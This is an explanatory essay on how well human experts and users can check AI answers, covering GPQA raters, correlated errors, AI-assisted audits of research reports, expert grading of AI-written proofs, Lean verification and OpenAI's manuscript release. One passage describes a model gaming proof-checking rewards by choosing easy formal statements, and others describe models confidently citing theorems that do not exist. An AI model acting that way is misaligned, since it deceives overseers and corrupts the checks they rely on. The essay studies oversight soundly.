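GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists then tried to answer them. Three skilled people from other fields also tried each question and could search the web. Specialists got about 65 per cent right in their own fields and the outsiders got 34 per cent, according to CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*, a web page that collects test results.

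Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25 per cent of them right on average. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the outsiders knew about 12 per cent of the answers, compared with about 53 per cent for the specialists.

Suppose a rater works out their own answer and approves the model's if the two match, and that the rater's mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options. The specialist then approves 65 per cent of correct answers and about 12 per cent of wrong ones, while the outsider approves 34 per cent of correct answers and 22 per cent of wrong ones. For a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, the specialist's approval raises the chance that an answer is correct to 89 per cent, and the outsider's raises it to only 70 per cent.

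Models have since become very good at these questions. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a question qualified if the specialists who checked it answered correctly and at most one of the three outsiders did. On 1 September 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 95.45 per cent, missing about nine questions. Another 25 models scored above 90 per cent, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

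Comparing that 95 per cent with the specialists' 65 exaggerates the models' lead. CodeSOTA lists the human figures beside the 198 Diamond questions, but they must come from a wider set, because 34 per cent is more than the one in three that the selection rule allows. Specialists presumably do better on Diamond, because the rule favours questions that specialists answered correctly. It also removed many questions that specialists get wrong, where a specialist rater is most likely to approve a wrong answer.

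### When a specialist and a model disagree

Even so, a model may well be more accurate than the specialist who judges it. Take a question with two options, and let e be the specialist's accuracy and m the model's. If their errors are independent, the specialist alone is right with probability e(1 − m), and the model alone with probability m(1 − e). They disagree only in these two cases, so

share of disagreements in which the specialist is right = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + m(1 − e))

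The table assumes a specialist who is right 74 per cent of the time.

| Model's accuracy | How often they disagree | Specialist right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 65% | 81% |
| 74% | 38% | 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 31% | 24% | 96% |
| 96% | 28% | 11% | 99% |

When the specialist and the weakest model disagree, the specialist is right about two times in three. That falls to about one in ten with the strongest model, whose accuracy is close to the best scores on GPQA Diamond. The specialist knows just as much in both cases, but the strongest model makes so few mistakes that most disagreements come from the specialist's mistakes. A clinic that let this specialist overrule the strongest model would reduce the accuracy of its answers from 96 to 74 per cent.

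Specialist approval remains useful for longer in training, because the gap between the specialist's approval rates for correct and incorrect answers, 74 and 26 per cent, stays the same however good the model is. Mild training raises the strongest model's accuracy about a sixth as fast as the weakest's, because the factor p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, falls from 0.24 to 0.038. A developer can therefore improve a model using the approval of a specialist who is wrong in nine out of ten disagreements with it, as long as the errors are independent.

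### When they make the same mistakes

If the model's and the specialist's errors aren't independent, the result can reverse. The strongest model gets four in 100 questions wrong. With independent errors, the specialist makes the same mistake on about one of those four. If the specialist instead makes the same four mistakes but still gets 74 questions right overall, the specialist is wrong whenever the two disagree, and approves every wrong answer but only 77 per cent of the correct ones. Training for this specialist's approval would make the model worse. The two approval rates are equal when the specialist shares about three of the model's four mistakes, so a developer can tolerate roughly that much overlap.

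Models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, and more often when both models were accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

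These figures are for pairs of models, and human specialists learn differently from models. But exam writers choose wrong options that tempt people, and the same options may tempt a model. If a GPQA specialist who got a question wrong picked the model's wrong option 87 per cent of the time, the false approval rate in the earlier matching example would rise from 12 to 30 per cent.

Errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 model judges disagreed with the human reference answer on 38 items in one dataset. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. According to the paper, differences in difficulty could produce this pattern even if the judges shared no misconception.

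That explanation doesn't help a developer much. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The specialist gets 98 per cent of the easy ones right but can only guess on the hard ones, so the average is again 74 per cent. The model gets every easy question right and 92 per cent of the hard ones, an average of 96 per cent. The model then makes mistakes only on questions where the specialist approves right and wrong answers equally often. The overall approval rates, 75 per cent for right answers and 50 per cent for wrong ones, still look useful, but training on these verdicts can't correct any of the model's mistakes, as in the earlier example with one easy and one hard question.

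### How many true labels a weaker judge can save

A developer who only wants to measure a model's accuracy, without training it, can correct for a judge's errors if the true answer is available for some of the questions. The judge, human or machine, marks a large number of answers cheaply. On a small sample the developer also establishes the truth, and uses the sample to measure how far the judge's marks are off:

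estimated accuracy = average mark on all answers + average of (truth − mark) on the sample

This estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased, but a poor judge makes it noisy, so the sample has to be larger. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, with the best version of the method and unlimited marks from the judge, the share of true labels saved is the square of the correlation between mark and truth. They prove that this share is at most one half whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model being judged, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 true labels still needs at least 500.

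The saving is often far smaller than the limit. The figures below apply the formula to two-option questions with independent errors.

| Judge's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Largest share of true labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 60% | 84% |
| 74% | 60% | 22% |
| 96% | 96% | 46% |
| 74% | 96% | 4% |

In their own experiments, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

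Without a correction, a weaker judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right on 74 per cent of two-option questions, and two better models get all of those right and some others. Whenever a model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the model down. The judge therefore agrees with a 90 per cent accurate model on 84 per cent of questions, but with a 96 per cent accurate model on only 78 per cent. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely in such cases. They are plausible cases, because the paper cites evidence that the better of two image or text classifiers gets right nearly every item the weaker one does. When Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, which was 79 per cent accurate, judge ten leading models, the ranking changed a great deal but didn't fully reverse.

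Later work still requires true labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing two models is riskier than scoring one, because a correction that works for one model's answers may not work for the other's.

### Checking research reports

GPQA's questions are short, and each has one right answer. A more typical job for a specialist today is to check a long report that an AI system wrote after searching the literature. One page may contain dozens of claims from as many papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists do this.

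The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each had published as first author in their field and proposed six research questions from it. AI systems wrote reports on the questions, and each specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident they could check. The main test set has 15 reports, which implies only about five specialists. They judged whether the scientific literature as a whole supported each selected sentence, so a citation that seemed to support it was not enough.

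About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests, some true and some false. The researchers made the false ones by putting an error into a real sentence from a report. In one, they swapped the two papers credited with two findings about antibiotic resistance in soil. In another, they changed the frequency of a resistance gene from one in every 1,000 bacterial cells to one in every 300. For the true ones, they chose narrow statements with a clear citation and confirmed that the source supported them. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

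Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly, or 60.8 per cent. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84 per cent, because 120 of them were planted errors, but the specialists didn't know the proportions, and rejecting everything would be useless in practice. Their false approval rate is more informative. They approved between 28 and 47 per cent of the planted errors in their own fields, from 33 errors if they recognised none of the 23 true claims to 56 if they recognised all of them.

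Lack of time probably explains part of this. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that one difficult claim could take hours to settle because the evidence was spread across several technical papers. The whole project, including every later round of checking, used a little over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim.

### Specialists as auditors

The same specialists did much better when they had a specific objection to consider. In Huang and colleagues' procedure, Audit-then-Score, an AI agent checks the same claims and must submit its reasons and evidence wherever its verdict differs from the current label. The specialist compares these with the existing reasons and keeps or changes the label. The revised labels become the new standard for scoring the agent, and a stronger agent starts the next round.

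Accuracy on the hidden tests was 60.8 per cent after the unaided round and rose to 80.4, 85.3 and 90.9 per cent after the three audits. The false approval rate can't have been higher than 11 per cent after the third audit, since only 13 of the 143 labels were wrong. The audits took less work than the original labelling. Of the 621 claims in the test set, 361 needed a specialist's attention in the first audit and 182 in the last, and the three audits together used about a third of the specialists' time.

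The first audit shows where the improvement came from. These counts follow from the percentages that Huang and colleagues report.

| Before the audit | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists were right in 23 of the 63 disputes, or 37 per cent, as the disagreement formula predicts when they are 61 per cent accurate and the agent is 73 per cent accurate. On these claims, the specialists and the agent were both wrong 11.2 per cent of the time, barely more than the 10.7 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

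When they disagreed with the agent, the specialists accepted 80 per cent of its correct verdicts and 17 per cent of its wrong ones. Deferring to the agent every time would have given an accuracy of 73 per cent, so the audit was more accurate than either the specialist or the agent alone. Specialists who had missed a flaw in a sentence could usually recognise it once the agent pointed it out, and could usually tell when the agent's complaint was mistaken. The procedure could not catch mistakes that the agent and the specialist shared, because these caused no dispute. Correcting those 16 labels, shown in the last row of the table, required a better agent.

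Some of the gain may have other causes. The specialists returned to the same claims several times, and no comparison group rechecked them without an agent's help. The agents also improved from round to round, from a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1 to the team's own checker running on GPT-5, so it is unclear how much the last agent contributed to the final 90.9 per cent. In each round, a specialist weighed one challenge against an existing label. These results don't establish whether argument still helps when its author is trying to win.

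### Planted errors and natural ones

Planting errors lets researchers count false approvals without settling hard scientific questions, but it makes the percentages difficult to apply to ordinary reports. The unaided specialists' score of 60.8 per cent on the hidden tests is therefore not an estimate of how often a specialist is right about a sentence in a report. In the final labelling, 84 per cent of the hidden tests were labelled unsupported, compared with 27 per cent of the test claims that the researchers hadn't falsified. If the specialists had recognised every true test claim, and judged natural claims equally well, they would have scored about 87 per cent on the more natural mix.

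The 27 per cent figure also has limitations. It is based on the audited labels, which still contain errors, and the team deliberately oversampled claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

Natural errors may also be harder or easier to catch than planted ones. Huang and colleagues modelled the planted errors on mistakes they had seen in real reports, but a person chose each one and knew it was wrong. An AI system may misread a paper because the paper is confusing, and the specialist and the checking agent may then misread it too. Errors planted by hand don't arise this way, so the near-independence in the first audit might not hold for natural errors.

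In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI answers about papers the scientists had written, instead of planting errors in the answers. In one answer, about tests of a microphone array, the expert noticed that the AI had left out the main early test, from which the team had learned most. A model developer who read the same answer could say only that it lacked detail.

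In a second phase, ten more scientists readily noticed wrong and incomplete answers, but tended to overlook subtle fabrications and faulty citations until the researchers gave them a list of 20 common error patterns. The researchers didn't count what the scientists missed, so the study gives no false approval rate. It suggests that specialists miss naturally occurring errors of the kinds that Huang and colleagues planted, and that knowing where to look helps, as it did with an agent's objection.

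Huang and colleagues also compared their best checker's verdicts with expert labels in older collections. In 30 sampled disputes from ExpertQA, whose labels have no evidence attached, new experts who couldn't see either verdict sided with the checker 28 times. In SciFact, each label comes with sentences from a paper's abstract, and the team set aside 12 of 29 disputes because those sentences didn't support the label. Experts could settle ten of the rest, and they sided with the checker on four. The ExpertQA experts could use language models while deciding, which may have tilted them towards the checker. Still, old expert labels with no evidence attached do badly against a strong model, much as one would expect from the disagreement formula.

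### Noticing an error without changing the score

In the audits, specialists who recognised a good objection changed their labels, but experts don't always do so. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 educational videos on ten qualities, from factual accuracy to pacing, on a five-point scale. The raters first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable planted errors.

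The raters disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted scores and 10 per cent of the AI's reasonable ones. They noticed 55 per cent of the four-point errors and 29 per cent of the two-point errors. Yet they revised only 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI's score was planted and 17 per cent where it was reasonable.

The errors were in the AI's scores and the videos were unchanged, so a rater who had already scored a video sensibly was right to keep that score after seeing a silly one from the AI. But the experiment shows that a final score can leave out what the rater noticed. If developers collect only final scores, they lose the raters' objections, which were a fairly good sign that the AI's score was wrong.

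The raters' average error against the reference did fall, from 0.87 points to 0.73, on the items where the AI's scores were unaltered. However, one researcher had set the reference after reading the AI's comments, and the improvement was smaller when measured against averages of the raters' own blind scores. As with the audits, nobody re-rated the videos without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

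### Where expertise runs out

The most worrying error in the video study was one the researchers hadn't planted. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, when it happens before division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI judge caught the mistake. The raters were experts in teaching, which helps with judging pacing and examples, but catching this error required knowledge of cell biology. Dong and colleagues had left out any planted error that required knowledge from outside the video, so we can infer little from the 44 per cent about mistakes like this one.

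Specialists can be unreliable even on topics close to their own. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues asked researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning to check reports about language models that retrieve documents, and vice versa. Both groups were often slower and made more errors outside their own topic. Adding a second specialist didn't reliably help. If the second knew the topic slightly less well, they often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. A developer who hires "PhD-level raters" for a broad subject may therefore get raters who are working outside their specialty on most of the questions.

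Even the right specialist needs enough time to check an answer. A chemist who knows the reaction can judge an answer to a short GPQA question in minutes, but may have to find and read three papers before approving a simple-looking sentence in a literature review. An agent that finds the right passage for the specialist saves some of that time, which is probably one reason the audits worked.

Some questions have no single right answer, even for a specialist. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Sovrano, had 47 business experts write 413 open-ended problems based on cases they had worked on. Two experts in the relevant field then ranked six models' answers to each problem. This took about five hours per problem, yet their rankings correlated at only 0.34, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Excluding ties, the two experts agreed on the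 order of about two thirds of the pairs of answers, no better than InstructGPT's contractors.

Some of that disagreement may be reasonable, since two good managers can prefer different plans, and knowing more about business wouldn't change that. Specialists who referee mathematical proofs have a clearer standard, because a step either follows or it doesn't. The business experts had a somewhat clearer standard when they used a checklist, written in advance by the problem's author, of five to ten things a good answer had to contain. Rankings based on the checklist correlated at 0.43 between experts.

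## Mathematicians and proof checkers judging research proofs

If two mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid, one of them is wrong, but finding out which can take a specialist days. A research proof leaves out details that its author expects colleagues to fill in, and one bad step among hundreds can invalidate it.

### Ten unpublished problems

In an exercise called First Proof, eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their own research on 5 February 2026 and invited anyone to try solving them with AI. They had proofs of all ten, each at most five pages long, but hadn't published them, so that models couldn't look them up. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the organisers' own tests of language models produced a confident proof of every problem, but only two of the proofs were correct.

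OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February, as the organisers released their solutions. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that the company had at first believed its attempt on problem 2 was likely correct, but now thought it was wrong, based on the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. The company still expected at least five attempts to be correct, and several others were under review.

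OpenAI's researchers know mathematics well and had feedback from experts, but they still approved a wrong proof. Their procedure may have contributed, because for some problems they generated a few attempts and posted the one they judged best. This is a small-scale version of keeping the highest-scoring of N answers, and it can also favour a persuasive mistake. The correction came quickly because the problem's author had a solution to compare with and many specialists wanted to read the attempt. A contractor who ranks answers usually has neither a solution to compare with nor specialists reading the same answer.

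Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that the models had together solved "maybe eight" of the ten problems, while also producing thousands of pages of garbage. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes two kinds of mistakes that are hard to spot. A model may cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, so a reader has to find the cited paper and compare the wording. It may also make an error deep in a tedious calculation, which the reader has to redo to find the error.

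### Thirty referees and four systems

Nobody formally graded the February attempts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second batch of ten problems, for which the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited referees. Each problem had an unpublished solution of at most eight pages, which another expert had checked. In April the people who wrote the problems tried them on several leading models, and none of the models solved any.

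Four systems then had 24 hours to answer without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models repeatedly and have them check or improve each other's work. Only publicly available models could take part, which ruled out Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

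The authors of each problem suggested specialists in its field, and three agreed to referee each one, making thirty in all. They met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three of them read each solution, which carried an animal codename in place of the system's name. They could ask each other to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgments. An editorial board then turned their reports into one of four grades:

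- essentially flawless, where any complaints concern style
- minor revisions, where a few errors are easy to correct
- major revisions, where the strategy may work but repairing the proof would take significant work
- reject, where the strategy isn't clearly salvageable

Some referees were unsure how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to consider whether they would trust a competent colleague's fix for the gap without checking it. They also said that a correct, comprehensible solution should be rated minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations.

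| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Solutions needed one of the top two grades to pass. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, and Momus's developers say that faults also damaged Momus's run.

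Under the rule about bad writing, referees judged correctness separately from everything else that mathematicians care about. Three systems passed problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them never cited it. One followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels, and a journal would probably have rejected it immediately for that. The referees objected strongly but still passed the solutions. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers couldn't separate accuracy from tone in this way, even when they gave each its own rating.

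The rejected solutions show what specialists contribute. On problem 4, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, then deduced the result in a few lines. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, about random processes, ChatGPT treated a result as true everywhere, though it holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning that any exceptions have probability zero. The proof depended on that difference, and the editors remark that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

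Specialists could still disagree about an incomplete proof. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 relied on a claim that it said was in the literature. The referees found that the claim wasn't there, but they thought it was probably true and spent a long time looking for a way to prove it. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution, and the editors rejected it. The grade depended on how hard the missing proof looked, even though the claim itself is either true or false. Because some answers were borderline, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives ProofCouncil's score as six or seven and ChatGPT's as four or five.

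In the editors' summaries, the referees disagree only between neighbouring grades, and no solution is one that one referee would have passed and another rejected. That is encouraging, although the referees spent two days in the same building discussing the same proofs, so they didn't judge them entirely independently. The exercise also can't provide a false approval rate, because there was no check on whether a proof of a true statement was valid other than the referees' reading. The editors did know which statements were true, and two of Momus's answers failed at once because they tried to prove the opposite.

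That reading took a lot of time. If all thirty referees worked both days, they spent up to 60 working days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half on each. ChatGPT's ten answers cost $117 to produce, or about $12 each.

### How far graders agree

Estimating how often one mathematician would reverse another's verdict requires having several people grade the same proofs separately. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *IMProofBench*, a benchmark of 77 research-level problems. Each problem's author grades the models' answers from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution) without knowing which model wrote which. For 43 questions, additional mathematicians also graded the answers, which gave 144 pairs of verdicts to compare.

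The graders gave the same score in 56.2 per cent of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 89.6 per cent. Two people choosing scores at random would match 25 per cent of the time and come within one point 63 per cent of the time, so the 89.6 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. A one-point gap can also be the difference between major progress and a complete proof, which is what matters to anyone deciding whether to believe a theorem.

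Graders also marked eight yes-or-no features of each answer. They agreed 93.7 per cent of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7 per cent on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Agreement was 70.4 per cent on calculation errors and about 74 per cent on both invented facts and conceptual errors.

Graders agree more easily on the end result because they can compare the final answer with a sample solution. A fault in the reasoning can fit several labels. If a proof relies on a "well-known theorem" that is false, one grader may call this an invented fact, another a conceptual misunderstanding and a third a logical error, and all of them would be right to reject the proof. Schmitt and colleagues likewise attribute the lower figures to the subjectivity of diagnosing an error.

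Some of the agreement on errors may be due to chance. In the benchmark's main results, graders marked most kinds of error in well under 20 per cent of answers. Two graders who each flagged a random 15 per cent of answers would agree about 75 per cent of the time, mostly because both left the same answers unmarked. The regraded answers may have contained more errors than that, in which case chance would explain less of the agreement. Still, a developer training a model on mathematicians' verdicts could rely much more safely on their judgment of whether a proof succeeds than on their labels for what went wrong.

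Schmitt and colleagues found that the disagreements sometimes arose because the additional grader didn't know that a theorem cited by the model exists and applies, and so marked a correct solution wrong. They expect the problems' own authors to make this mistake less often. It is also easy to accept a wrong proof, because models tend to include one false claim, stated confidently, in an otherwise sound argument. Different models sometimes take the same false shortcut, so a reader who compares two proofs may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

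A correct final answer is weak evidence of a correct proof, so checking answers automatically can't replace having someone read the argument. On questions with both automatically checked answers and human grades, the correlation between models' answer scores and the human grades was 0.51.

Other recent projects provide little evidence. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had two experts grade each proof where possible and a third settle disagreements. The proofs were at the level of advanced university courses, and grading more than 1,300 of them took more than 1,000 hours, or roughly three quarters of an hour each. The Ramanujan Challenge, a number theory contest, had the resources for only one human grader for each part of a submission, so there is no way to know how often a second grader would have disagreed.

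### What a proof checker verifies

The Ramanujan Challenge attracted 228 submissions in July and August 2026, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, describe how the organisers judged them. Some of the code was in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The check works as follows:

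1. Someone writes the claim as a formal statement, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or a model writes a proof, using instructions such as "split into two cases" or "apply this earlier theorem".
3. Lean expands the instructions into a full argument with no gaps.
4. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. If any step breaks them, Lean rejects the proof.

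Every theorem a proof uses must have passed the same check, down to the axioms, the few assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Lean rejects an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of a theorem that isn't in the cited paper, however confidently it is written. Barring a bug in the kernel, the false approval rate for the formal statement is zero however clever the prover is, as it is when checking a factorisation.

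Lean lets authors leave gaps openly while a proof is in progress. The command `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and `axiom` adds a new assumption. A short script can find both. Sorani and colleagues judged none of the code with such gaps to be correct, compared with 58 per cent of the code in the other Lean submissions. The remaining 42 per cent used neither command but still fell short, for instance because it proved only part of the result or its definitions didn't match the problem.

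### What people still have to read

Lean can't tell whether the formal statement is the one that people had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and resisted proof for centuries, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean it might look like this:

`theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : 2 < n) : ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n`

In words, every even natural number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, p and q. The line looks right, but suppose somebody has carelessly defined `IsPrime` elsewhere in the file to include every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because n is always the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. Lean would correctly accept the proof, although the fact it proves has nothing to do with primes.

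Real mismatches can be harder to see. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. A statement may also include an extra condition that no object satisfies, which makes it vacuously true. In the Ramanujan Challenge, the organisers evaluated four Lean submissions for one open conjecture. One was a complete and correct proof, and another proved only partial results. The other two had major problems and hadn't formalised the conjecture's statement at all.

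Sorani and colleagues say that a person who wants to verify a formal proof needs to inspect only the statement, the definitions and the axioms. This puts a limit on how often approval can go wrong:

share of claims approved but false ≤ share whose formal statement is wrong but approved + share where the checker accepts an invalid proof

The last term is close to zero, so approval is about as reliable as people's reading of the formal statement, however long or difficult the proof is.

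Lean proofs can greatly reduce how much readers have to check. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each argument. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article by the software company noze, points out that the release lists its main results with the name of each formal statement and the axioms used, so readers have twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. Suppose each page, or each statement, has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a serious fault that readers miss. The chance of at least one is then 71 per cent for 249 pages and 6 per cent for twelve statements. This comparison overstates Lean's advantage, because a formal statement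 can take more thought than a page of prose and readers also have to check its definitions.

Someone has to read those statements. The August release was labelled "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI systems had done the reviewing so far. Reading the statements matters even more if a developer rewards a model for passing Lean's check. A model that also writes the formal statement could earn the reward by choosing one that is easy to prove, and training would then make bad translations more common. People can prevent this by settling the statement before the model starts work.

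The paper that accompanies a formal proof can also contain a mistake, even when the theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound. In Ramanujan submissions whose Lean code had no open gaps, the graders judged 49 per cent of the written proofs correct, compared with 11 per cent in those with gaps. A complete formalisation is therefore a good sign, but a reader who wants to learn the method from the paper can't assume its steps are correct.

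### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. A company representative told Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, that about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

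The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but the share with faults is probably higher, because this figure includes only manuscripts whose faults had already been found.

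Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the half or more of the results that have no Lean proof. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

Those failures affect how far anyone should trust the successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest. A reviewer who approves 95 per cent of correct proofs and 2 per cent of wrong ones would approve 285 correct proofs and 74 wrong ones. About one approved proof in five would be wrong. If the reviewer approved 10 per cent of wrong proofs, which would be a good result for a specialist in most of the studies described so far,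 more than half of the approved proofs would be wrong. A formal check rejects wrong proofs even when the model fails on most problems, provided the formal statements of the problems are right.

When a result has no formal proof, readers have to follow the text, and an editor who rejects an unreadable paper may be rejecting a correct proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, had he received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Opinions vary, though, and Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that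 the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors.

Mathematicians can check a single AI result thoroughly when it matters enough. When an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, the company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it, as noze recounts. The October release is too big to check this way. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 of those results lack a Lean proof. Refereeing them at the second First Proof batch's rate of a day and a half each would take more than 300 working days from specialists in many different fields. The solutions in that batch were also no more than 12 pages long, so longer proofs could take more time.

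OpenAI has promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If it does, anyone will be able to compare how often mathematicians find serious errors in results with and without formal proofs, and check whether the errors in results with formal proofs are in their statements.

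## Users judging advice, with and without learning the outcome

Someone who asks a chatbot which mortgage to take can't verify the answer by rereading it, as a mathematician can with a proof, but may learn in a few years whether the advice was good. Developers collect ratings from users like this too, for instance through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. How reliably those ratings indicate truth depends on whether users had learned how the advice turned out before they rated it.

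### Advice that users can judge at once, later or never

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary shopping. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. Car repairs are a typical case. Winand Emons notes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) that new brake shoes work just as well if there was nothing wrong with the old ones, so the driver can't tell from using them whether the repair was needed.

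Chatbot users can judge some answers immediately, some only after acting on them, and some perhaps never. A user who asks for a shorter version of an email can see right away whether it says the right things. A user who asks for a bread recipe finds out whether it works after baking the loaf. But a user who takes antibiotics for a cold on a chatbot's advice, and recovers within a week, will probably never learn that the pills didn't help. A thumbs-up given as soon as the answer appears is well informed only in the email example.

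Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other experts make good decisions quickly. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that an intuition should be trusted only if two conditions are met, however confident the person feels. The environment must be regular enough for visible cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have learned those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

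A programmer who runs a model's code all day meets both conditions fairly well, and may get good at recognizing confident answers that are unfounded. Someone who asks it about ancient history fails the second, because nothing happens to show them when an answer is wrong. The first condition can also fail, because a developer can change the model overnight, and the signs of a good answer may change with it.

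### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

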